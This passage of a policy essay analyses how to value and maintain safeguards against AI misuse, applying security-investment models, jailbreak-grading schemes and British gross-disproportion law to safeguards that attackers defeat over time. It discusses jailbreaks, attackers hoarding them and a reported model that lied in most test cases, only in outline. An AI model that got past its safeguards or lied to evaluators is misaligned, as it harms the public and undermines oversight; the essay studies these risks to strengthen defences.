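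Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model then and got it to find the flaw before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that gets a model to find the same flaw today adds no capability, because every scanner already detects it. IT Brief reports that a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks is rated CJS-4, at the other end of the scale.

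Staff may raise the calculated rating but never lower it, so a developer cannot argue a bad score down. The developer can still choose a low score for capability gain at the start, however. Reasons to raise the rating include a single output that is dangerous in itself, such as an unknown flaw in widely used software, and a jailbreak that relies on something so basic to the model that it will take a long time to fix.

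Version 1.0 of the Frontier Model Forum's framework, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, has a similar structure. It scores four components from zero to three and treats capability gain as the most important, so high scores on the others cannot make up for a lack of capability gain. The baseline also moves as models improve. In one example, a jailbroken model that helps someone knock a website offline scores zero for capability gain if it does no better than the black-market services that already sell such attacks. The Forum asked for comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the system before then.

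A moving baseline is right in principle, because a safeguard can prevent only uplift. It would also help developers decide which blocks to keep. A repair that stops a jailbreak that no longer adds any capability still turns away honest users while preventing almost no harm. Anthropic already applies this idea to Fable 5. It aims to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but to let it find the rest, because defenders need to find flaws to fix them.

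It is hard to decide what counts as an alternative. The Forum's baseline can include other AI models with weaker safeguards. Suppose two equally capable models have the same jailbreak. Each developer can point out that the attacker could use the other model, and so score the jailbreak as zero, although fixing both models would prevent harm. The same problem arose with the two £10 million developers. An assessor could avoid it by leaving out of the baseline any model that its developer can repair, and counting only open-weight models and other tools that nobody can withdraw.

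The developer also usually does the scoring and has an interest in a generous baseline. Anthropic relied on such a comparison when it described the bypass that Amazon had discovered as minor. Techzine agreed, but said it was judging from very limited knowledge of the details. To check a score of zero, outsiders would need to know which alternatives the developer compared and on which tasks.

### How much to spend on security

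In Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, the question is how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. Let L be the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one, and v the chance that an attempt succeeds if the firm spends nothing more. After the firm spends z, that chance falls to S(z, v). The net benefit is

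[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The firm should spend on security until the last pound prevents one pound of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra pound prevents less loss than the one before, and that no amount of money makes the information perfectly safe.

In one of their examples, L is $400,000 and an attempt is certain to succeed if the firm does nothing. Spending $100,000 halves the chance of a breach and saves $200,000, for a net gain of $100,000. Spending $300,000 cuts the chance to a quarter and saves $300,000, which only covers its cost. The best amount is $100,000, a quarter of the expected loss.

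Gordon and Loeb prove that for two broad families of S, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37 per cent, and it is often much less. In the second family, spending does little to protect information that is already very exposed. With the same $400,000 and a matching value for how well security spending works, the firm should spend only if v is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Refusal training on an open-weight model resembles the case above 0.7, since the developer can spend a great deal on strengthening it and attackers can still remove it cheaply.

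The 37 per cent ceiling has become a well-known rule of thumb, but it depends on the shape of S. Gordon and Loeb left open whether it held for every function that met their conditions. Kjell Hausken found the first exceptions by changing some of those conditions, including the assumption that returns diminish from the start. Jan Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, then found exceptions within the original conditions. He started from functions in which a firm can remove the risk completely by spending a fixed sum b:

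S(z, v) = v × (1 − z/b)^k

When k is just above 2, the best amount to spend can approach 50 per cent of the expected loss. Willemson showed that a small adjustment makes such functions meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions without changing this result. Dropping a technical requirement about smoothness as well would let k approach 1 and the best amount approach 100 per cent. With k near 1, protection rises almost in a straight line with spending until it is complete, so the last pound buys nearly as much protection as the first.

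Nobody knows which shape fits AI safeguards. In the earlier example of novices planning an attack, each of the first three weeks of delay prevented £1 million of harm, which is closer to Willemson's straight line than to Gordon and Loeb's curves. But the shape also depends on what each extra week costs the developer, and developers don't publish that. Returns may even rise at first when attackers can switch models. A somewhat better safeguard on one model achieves little while another remains easy to misuse.

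Even where the ceiling holds, it applies only to the firm's own losses, and most of the harm from misuse falls on strangers. If a developer bore 5 per cent of the harm, the share of the cost of a workplace death that falls on the employer, the ceiling would be less than 2 per cent of the total expected harm. Gordon and Loeb wrote that their model leaves out the effects of one party's decisions on others, covers a single period, and assumes that attackers do not react to what the firm does. They also excluded catastrophic losses, because a firm facing one would want to pay more than the average loss to avoid it.

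### Waiting to see where attackers strike

In Böhme and Moore's model, attackers react to defences. A defender owns an asset that attackers can reach in 25 ways, and can pay to block each way separately. The defender knows what each defence costs but can only guess what each attack would cost the attacker. The attacker knows the cost of each attack, and in each round uses the cheapest one still open if it is profitable. The defender then sees which attack was used and can block it before the next round.

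One model compares a defender who must choose every defence at the start with one who can add more later. The defender protects an asset worth $1 million and loses $25,000 in each successful attack.

| Uncertainty about attack costs (σ) | Defences, one chance to choose | Rounds with an attack | Defences at the start, more allowed later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
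| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At moderate uncertainty (σ = 1), the defender who can wait starts with three fewer defences and suffers more than twice as many attacks, but earns a higher return on security spending: 52.8 per cent, compared with 31.2 per cent for the defender with one chance. The return is higher because less of the money goes on defences that nobody would have tested. Böhme and Moore therefore argue that some breaches are a side-effect of sensible spending and not necessarily a sign of incompetence.

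When a defender has little idea of where attackers will strike and only one chance to buy defences, it buys none. A defender who can add more later still starts with either three or seven defences. AI developers face something like this uncertainty, because known jailbreaking techniques can be combined in so many ways. For them, the realistic alternative to adding defences in stages may be no serious defence at all.

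High installation costs that cannot be recovered shift the advice somewhat towards buying defences early. Böhme and Moore found that, at moderate uncertainty, such costs lead a defender who can wait to buy more defences at the start. Training a new classifier from scratch carries this kind of cost, while adjusting an existing one is much cheaper.

### When the first loss may be catastrophic

Waiting works in this model because each attack costs 2.5 per cent of the asset and the defender learns from it where to spend next. At moderate uncertainty, a defender who waits is attacked in an additional 3.7 per cent of rounds. At $25,000 an attack, the extra attacks cost an average of $925 a round, which is less than the defender saves by waiting. If each attack cost $25 million and nothing else changed, the extra attacks would cost $925,000 a round, and the defender would buy the three extra defences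 immediately.

That sum still treats the loss as an average over many rounds. If the first successful attack could kill thousands of people, the developer could not offset that loss with later savings, and the people harmed would not benefit from what the developer learned. Böhme and Moore note, about smaller losses, that their model covers only the defender's private costs, so a choice that is rational for the defender may still call for public policy to correct it.

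Waiting is more dangerous still when attackers hoard jailbreaks. Böhme and Moore's attacker strikes as soon as an attack is profitable, so the defender learns something about the weakest remaining point in every round. If an attacker saves a jailbreak for a more capable model, the developer learns nothing about it until it is used. In the early rounds, the developer sees and defends against only the jailbreaks that people thought not worth keeping. It then learns about the serious one when the model is most capable and the first loss is largest.

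Waiting seems reasonable for fraud and other harms that consist of many small losses, if the developer counts the losses of its customers' victims as well as its own. It is a poor strategy for biological weapons. Hacking falls in between, since most attacks do limited damage but some, like the August attack on print-management software, reach hundreds of victims.

Even for the worst harms, developers can follow part of Böhme and Moore's advice. The defender in their model benefits from learning which attack is cheapest, whether a criminal or a red team reveals it. A developer that pays people to attack its safeguards before release and throughout the model's service can spend on defenses in stages as those people find weaknesses, without waiting for a disaster to reveal them. The red team would have to test the abilities of the next model as well as the present one, because hoarders are waiting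 for those abilities.

A developer can also start with strict safeguards and relax them later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology filter. This burdens legitimate users at first, but the developer can learn about wrongful refusals from customer complaints and check them in its logs, whereas attackers who get through have strong reason not to report it.

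## Applying gross disproportion to protection that must be renewed

Suppose the safeguard in the £20 million example would cost the developer £40 million over the model's three years, including business lost by turning away honest customers, and the developer never repairs it. If its protection halves every six months, it averts £12.8 million of harm. At a disproportion factor of 3, the developer does not have to spend more than £38.3 million to avert that much harm, so it may decline the safeguard.

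If repairs add £10 million a year, the cost rises to £70 million. If attackers defeat the safeguard every four months, the developer takes half a month to repair it, and misuse triples in the meantime, the safeguard averts £34.7 million of harm. Three times that is about £104 million, which exceeds the cost, so the developer must pay for both the safeguard and its repairs.

| | Never repaired | Repaired |
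|---|---|---|
| Cost over three years | £40m | £70m |
| Harm averted | £12.8m | £34.7m |
| Cost divided by benefit | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Most the developer could have to spend | £38.3m | £104m |
| Harm that still happens | £47.2m | £25.3m |

The more expensive plan passes because the repairs are better value than the safeguard alone. They cost £30 million and avert another £21.9 million of harm, which is about £1.40 per pound of harm averted, compared with about £3.10 for the unrepaired safeguard. The comparison slightly favours the unrepaired safeguard, which would avert only £6 million if the first defeat ended its protection permanently.

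A small error could reverse the first verdict, because the cost exceeds the limit by only 4 per cent, well within the margin of error that HSE allows for. The choice of disproportion factor matters more. At a factor of 10, the developer would have to buy the safeguard even without repairs. At a factor of 2, the limit for the repaired safeguard would be £69.3 million, and the developer could decline both plans. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a since-withdrawn HSE note for inspectors of major hazard sites, put the factor at 1 or 2 for risks close to negligible and at least 10 for risks close to unacceptable. A factor of 3 therefore suits a model that people misuse mostly for fraud better than one that could help somebody start an epidemic.

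### Whether rapid decay excuses the developer

Applied this way, the test requires a developer to spend less on a safeguard that attackers defeat faster, because that safeguard averts less harm. The most capable models probably attract the most skilled attackers, so the test seems to have the uncomfortable effect of requiring the least from the developers under the heaviest attack.

Repairs don't remove the problem, because faster attacks also mean more repairs. In the example, the £30 million pays for eight repairs at £3.75 million each. The next table uses the same price per repair, half-month repair time and surge in misuse, and varies only how long attackers take to defeat the safeguard.

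| Time to defeat | Average number of repairs | Total cost | Harm averted | Limit at a factor of 3 | Must the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 4.2 | £56m | £43.8m | £131m | Yes |
| 4 months | 8.0 | £70m | £34.7m | £104m | Yes |
| 3 months | 10.3 | £79m | £29.1m | £87m | Yes |
| 2 months | 14.4 | £94m | £19.2m | £58m | No |

The answer changes at about two and three quarter months. Below that, the developer may decline the safeguard even if it would repair every defeat on time.

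Defenders of the test can reply that a developer must be judged on the best version of the safeguard it could run, including the upkeep. HSE's guidance supports them. Where several options pass the test, HSE expects the duty-holder to adopt the one that leaves the least risk, and it will not accept a less protective option on the grounds that it is much cheaper. So a developer can't reject a safeguard as poor value after assessing only the version that nobody repairs, just as it couldn't assess a machine guard on the assumption that its hinges are never replaced.

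AI developers already describe upkeep as part of their protection. In *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, from the US policy group ARI, Ben Hayum lists the layers that Anthropic uses. They include filters on requests and answers, reviews of past conversations, bounties, searches of public forums for new jailbreaks, and teams that retrain the defences after a defeat. Hayum calculates that five layers that each stop 90 per cent of attacks would let through only 0.001 per cent if they were independent. But upkeep isn't an independent layer, because a repair team can only act on a jailbreak that somebody has noticed. If 1 per cent of attacks get past the filters and the reviewers never see them, the share that gets through is at least a thousand times Hayum's figure.

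Counting upkeep answers the objection when attackers take four months to defeat the safeguard, but not when they take two, since the table already includes the repairs. In the two-month case, the developer has to consider a different kind of measure, such as restricting the model's dangerous abilities to customers the developer has checked.

Suppose that restricting access would avert 95 per cent of the harm, or £57 million, and cost £150 million in lost business. For something new, HSE's guidance starts from an option already known to be reasonably practicable and asks whether going further is worth it. If attackers need four months, that starting point is the repaired safeguard. Restricting access would cost another £80 million and avert another £22.3 million, a ratio of 3.6, so the developer may decline to do it. If attackers need two months, no safeguard passes the test, and the starting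 point is an unprotected model. Restricting access then costs £150 million and averts £57 million, a ratio of 2.6, and the developer must do it. (An inspector who always started from an unprotected model would get 2.6 in both cases, and would require the restriction either way.)

So rapid decay can relieve a developer of the duty to repair a safeguard but leave it with a more expensive duty to restrict the model. This is the best answer to the objection, because attackers' success then does not reduce the developer's overall duty. But the answer works only if somebody assesses the restriction. A developer that compared only classifiers would conclude that it had nothing left to do.

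The answer also fails when the restriction costs too much. If it cost £180 million, the ratio would be above 3, and the developer could decline every option while £60 million of harm still occurred. The developer also estimates the lost business itself, and has an obvious reason to make the estimate large.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE's 2001 account of how it makes decisions, puts avoiding a hazard ahead of controlling it. HSE prefers plant that is safe by design to plant that relies on safety systems or on operators following procedures. Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data gives protection that needs much less renewal than a classifier does, although a capable model may be able to work out some of what is missing.

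HSE also regards some risks as unacceptable whatever the benefits of the activity. An operator must reduce them or stop, unless there are exceptional reasons not to. HSE accepts that it cannot reject a design if the business could not exist without it, but it expects such cases to be rare. A developer might argue that selling its model to everyone is essential to its business. But Anthropic already restricts access to Mythos 5, so such restrictions are compatible with running an AI company.

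### Five ways of giving credit

The test requires a figure for the harm a safeguard averts. An assessor could give the safeguard no credit, credit its strength on the day of release, credit its average strength over the model's life, let the credit expire unless new tests renew it, or credit only the delay before the first defeat. The table applies each option to the £20 million example, with a factor of 3.

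| Credit given | Never repaired | Repaired | What the developer must then buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £0 | Nothing |
| First-day strength | £54m | £54m | The safeguard, but no repairs |
| Lifetime average | £12.8m | £34.7m | The safeguard and its repairs |
| Expires after three months unless renewed | £4.5m | £4.5m | Nothing |
| Delay before the first defeat | £6m | £6m | Nothing |

An assessor deciding whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe may sensibly assume, as a precaution, that its safeguards will fail. AISI's success against every safeguard it had tested by the end of 2025 is a decent reason to do so. In a gross-disproportion calculation, however, giving safeguards no credit excuses the developer from providing any, because a measure that prevents no harm is never worth its cost. It also treats a model that anyone can easily jailbreak as no worse than one that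 resists nearly every attempt.

One advantage of using first-day strength is that it has been measured, whereas every other figure is a forecast when the developer decides whether to buy the safeguard. It is also a fair approximation if the model will have a short life or an unprotected equivalent will soon overtake it. In the example, if an equivalent appeared after three months, assuming constant protection would overstate the decaying safeguard's credit by only £0.7 million.

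Over three years the error is much larger, and it also affects decisions about repairs. An assessor who assumes that protection never falls will conclude that repairs restore nothing. The developer may then decline to spend £30 million on them, and the safeguard will decay as a result. Overstating a safeguard's strength therefore helps to justify buying it but weakens the case for maintaining it.

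The lifetime average fits the legal test best, because it counts both the good months and the bad ones. It is also the only one of the five that lets the developer compare different repair plans. But it depends on forecasts of how quickly attackers will succeed and how far misuse will rise afterwards, and the evidence for these is poor. The average also hides the worst periods. A safeguard that averts 58 per cent of harm over three years may be tolerable if the harm is fraud, but if one bad fortnight could lead to thousands of deaths, an assessor also needs to know how the safeguard performs at its worst.

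Credit that expires keeps the burden of proof on the developer, where British law puts it. The developer gets credit for, say, three months after a test, and keeps it only if a new test shows the safeguard still works. For the safeguard whose strength halves every six months, quarterly tests that credit the measured strength until the next test would give total credit of £15.1 million, compared with a true value of £12.8 million. Monthly tests would give £13.5 million. The tests need not be expensive. If testers cost £200 an hour, 1,000 hours of testing every quarter would add £2.4 million over three years to a £70 million programme.

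Expiring credit works poorly when a developer is deciding whether to buy the safeguard. On the day of release, the credit covers only the next three months, or £4.5 million, so the developer would never have to spend more than three times that, £13.5 million. Expiring credit is more useful for deciding whether a developer may keep selling a model than for deciding what to build. It is also only as reliable as the tests, which may miss a new jailbreak, and a half-month failure could easily begin and end between two of them.

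Credit for delay is the most realistic choice when protection can't be restored. Once somebody publishes a copy of an open-weight model with its refusal training removed, the safeguard provides no further protection. Delay can still be worth a lot if defenders use the time to fix the software attackers would have targeted, or if some attackers give up, like the less patient novices in the earlier example.

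The value of a delay depends on what happens when it ends. If a safeguard delays attackers by four months and they then cause the same £20 million of harm, the only benefit is that the harm comes later, which is worth about £100,000 at HSE's discount rate of 1.5 per cent a year. If the developer withdraws the model before they succeed, the delay averts the harm. Counting only the first delay undervalues safeguards on hosted models, where each repair can make attackers start again.

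### A limit that ignores cost

Under many AI safety policies, the company or regulator instead sets a limit on risk or capability, and the developer must add protection or stop when it reaches the limit. Clymer and colleagues' safety case works this way, with a maximum amount of expected harm.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* considers both approaches. Equity-based standards give everyone a right to a minimum level of protection, while utility-based standards compare costs with benefits. It criticises equity-based standards because regulators often base them on unrealistic worst cases and so demand measures that cost too much, and utility-based standards because they put no upper limit on risk. This second problem arose when restricting access cost £180 million.

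HSE therefore combines them. It treats a risk above a certain level as unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing it. Below that level, the duty-holder must keep reducing the risk until further cost would be grossly disproportionate. The upper limit for a member of the public is a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year. For a single major industrial site, HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. These limits "rarely bite", as HSE puts it, because most industries do much better.

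AI misuse might be an exception. Righetti's central estimate implies that future AI systems could add about 0.85 percentage points to the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic. If one developer's model accounted for a tenth of that increase, it would add 0.085 percentage points a year, about four times HSE's limit of 0.02 per cent for an industrial site. To get below the limit, a safeguard would have to remove more than 76 per cent of the model's added risk, and keep doing so.

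If the shares of harm averted in the £20 million example applied here, the repaired safeguard would remove 80 per cent of the risk when misuse is steady, just above the 76 per cent required. If misuse tripled after each defeat, it would remove only 58 per cent. The unrepaired safeguard would start at 90 per cent and fall below 76 per cent after about six weeks, so a developer could release the model legitimately and later be in breach without having changed anything.

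The comparison is only illustrative. Righetti's estimate is uncertain, and HSE derived its figure from industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames and warns that the figure may not suit very different risks. But the comparison shows that a developer applying the cost test can cite a safeguard's rapid weakening as a reason not to buy it, whereas under a fixed limit the same weakening means the developer has to act sooner.

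Under a fixed limit, a developer whose risk is just below the limit has no reason to reduce it further, even if a cheap repair would halve it. A limit on a model's capabilities, such as its hacking ability, also doesn't account for the decay of safeguards, because the model is equally capable before and after somebody defeats its classifier. A limit accounts for decay only if it covers the risk that remains after the safeguards, and that requires the same uncertain estimates as the cost test.

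### Existing rules on protection that changes

British law already requires employers to re-examine protection that may have stopped working, though it sets no timetable. According to HSEWatch's *How Often Must Risk Assessments Be Reviewed?*, regulation 3(3) of the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 requires an employer to review a risk assessment if there is reason to suspect it is no longer valid, or if the matters it covers have changed significantly. If the regulation applied to AI misuse, a published jailbreak would surely be reason to suspect that an assessment was no longer valid, but a private one would not, because the developer wouldn't know about it.

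HSE's guidance goes further and treats a risk as tolerable only if the duty-holder periodically checks that it is still as low as reasonably practicable. The withdrawn note for inspectors describes a continuing duty to keep reviewing risks and possible measures, and to question whether the existing measures are adequate. HSE also accepts weaker controls if sound evidence shows that a hazard is less dangerous than people thought, so a developer could stop repairing a safeguard once an open-weight model gives attackers everything the safeguard withholds. Since 2025, HSE has been reviewing its 2001 guidelines for inspectors on reasonable practicability, but it does not intend to change the principles behind its limits on tolerable risk.

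A developer could apply the cost test to each repair separately. In the example, a repair costs £3.75 million and the safeguard averts £1.5 million of harm for each month it works, so a repair is worth making if it will last at least 25 days. In the last 25 days before the model is retired, the developer could leave a defeated safeguard unrepaired. If misuse triples after a defeat, that period falls to about eight days.

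The most detailed rules on changing protection come from the European Union. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted the safety chapter, which covers the most powerful models.

Signatories must define the level of risk they consider acceptable and justify their choice. They must apply a safety margin that allows for uncertainty about how well their safeguards work, including the chance that someone circumvents them. Their safeguards must be robust enough against jailbreaking, given how they release the model. If a signatory can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, it must act before going ahead, for example by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. A developer who expected a safeguard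 to fail after six weeks therefore couldn't rely on its strength at release.

Signatories must also tell the EU's AI Office why they consider the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. This comes close to credit that expires, because the developer has to update its report if those conditions arise.

Signatories must reassess their overall safety framework at least every 12 months and send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. Six months is long enough for the unrepaired safeguard in the example to lose half its protection. Signatories must act sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their safeguards have become, or are likely to become, much less effective. AISI's evidence suggests they would have such grounds for almost any safeguard soon after release.

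A signatory can also skip the six-monthly report if the model's capabilities, tendencies and the ways people can use it have not changed since the last one. This exemption is a poor fit for safeguards that decay, because a safeguard can fail while the model stays the same. The developer would still have to update its report if it learned that the failure had undermined its reasoning, but a scheduled report would have made it check for such failures. The AI Office could fix this by treating a new jailbreak as a change in how people can use the model.

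The drafters wanted measures to be proportionate to the risk, but a signatory that finds a risk unacceptable cannot go ahead on the grounds that reducing it would be too expensive. This is stricter than British law on paper, but the signatory chooses its own definition of acceptable, so much depends on how hard the AI Office is prepared to question that definition.

AISI's 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards are closer to a method than a rule. AISI asks developers to state what their safeguards need to achieve, gather evidence that they achieve it, plan how to keep assessing them after release, and argue that the evidence and plan together are good enough. A strong test result without a plan for later testing is therefore an incomplete case, but AISI has no power to make developers follow the method.

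Most large American developers also have their own safety frameworks, which set thresholds for dangerous abilities and the protection each threshold requires. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, asked seven outside experts to grade them on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−, followed by OpenAI with a C+ and Google DeepMind with a C. The reviewers found that the frameworks were becoming more complete but sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. Without a numerical threshold, outsiders can't tell when a weakening safeguard has become too weak.

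### Whether to count promised upkeep

The repaired safeguard averts £34.7 million only if the developer keeps paying for repairs for three years. On the day of release, the developer has only promised those repairs, and AI companies have a mixed record of keeping safety promises.

Anthropic's case is the most important because its original commitment was the strongest. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company committed to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that version 3.0 of the policy dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company couldn't bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead". The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned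 pledges to pause on their own.

Other companies have kept their rules and disputed what they mean. OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with high cybersecurity capability, which should have triggered extra safeguards under its framework, according to Gallagher. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. xAI promised not to release a model that lied more than half the time on one test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models.

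Gallagher works for the Midas Project, a watchdog that looks for broken promises, so she is less likely to write about promises that companies kept. None of her examples is a promise to repair a safeguard. Companies have better reasons to keep that kind of promise, because a repair costs much less than a pause and the work is familiar. Anthropic, for example, had to repair its classifier before it could sell Fable 5 again.

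Holden Karnofsky's explanation for Anthropic's change of policy is still a warning for anyone who gives a safeguard credit for its upkeep. Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created enormous pressure to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting to them could have forced a slowdown. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. A developer whose credit depends on its safeguard still working will be under the same pressure when it decides whether a reported jailbreak counts as a defeat.

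The legal penalties for breaking a promise are small. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. In the example, a year of repairs costs £10 million, so a developer that cared only about money might prefer to pay the fine. Gallagher also points out that Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to comply with the law and left its more detailed commitments in its voluntary policy. An assessor should therefore check which document contains a promise of upkeep.

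Doubt about whether the developer will make the promised repairs makes little difference to whether it must buy the safeguard. Suppose it has a 50% chance of making every repair and otherwise makes none. The average cost is then £55 million and the average harm averted is £23.7 million, a ratio of 2.3, so the safeguard still passes. It would be strange for the developer's own unreliability to excuse it, since its legal duty depends on what it could reasonably do.

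Doubt about repairs matters far more when the assessor is judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If repairs are certain, £25.3 million of harm still happens. If there is an even chance of repairs, expected harm is £36.3 million, and the people who suffer the extra harm aren't helped by repairs the developer could have made. For this judgement, the assessor should count repairs only as far as the developer has shown that it makes them, for example by publishing when each defeat happened and how long each repair took. HSE takes a similar approach to major hazards. In *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases*, it tells inspectors to give sound engineering and operating practice more weight than arguments about the probability of failure.

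A promise to restrict access deserves more suspicion than a promise to make repairs. Restricting access is the last resort when no repaired safeguard is good enough, and the developer must give up revenue while its competitors keep selling. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened pledges of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI's leadership can overrule its internal safety group, and that nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell who has the power to halt a release without its executives' agreement. An assessor could give such a promise more weight if someone outside the company could enforce it, as the US Commerce Department could when it kept the right to reimpose its controls on Fable 5.
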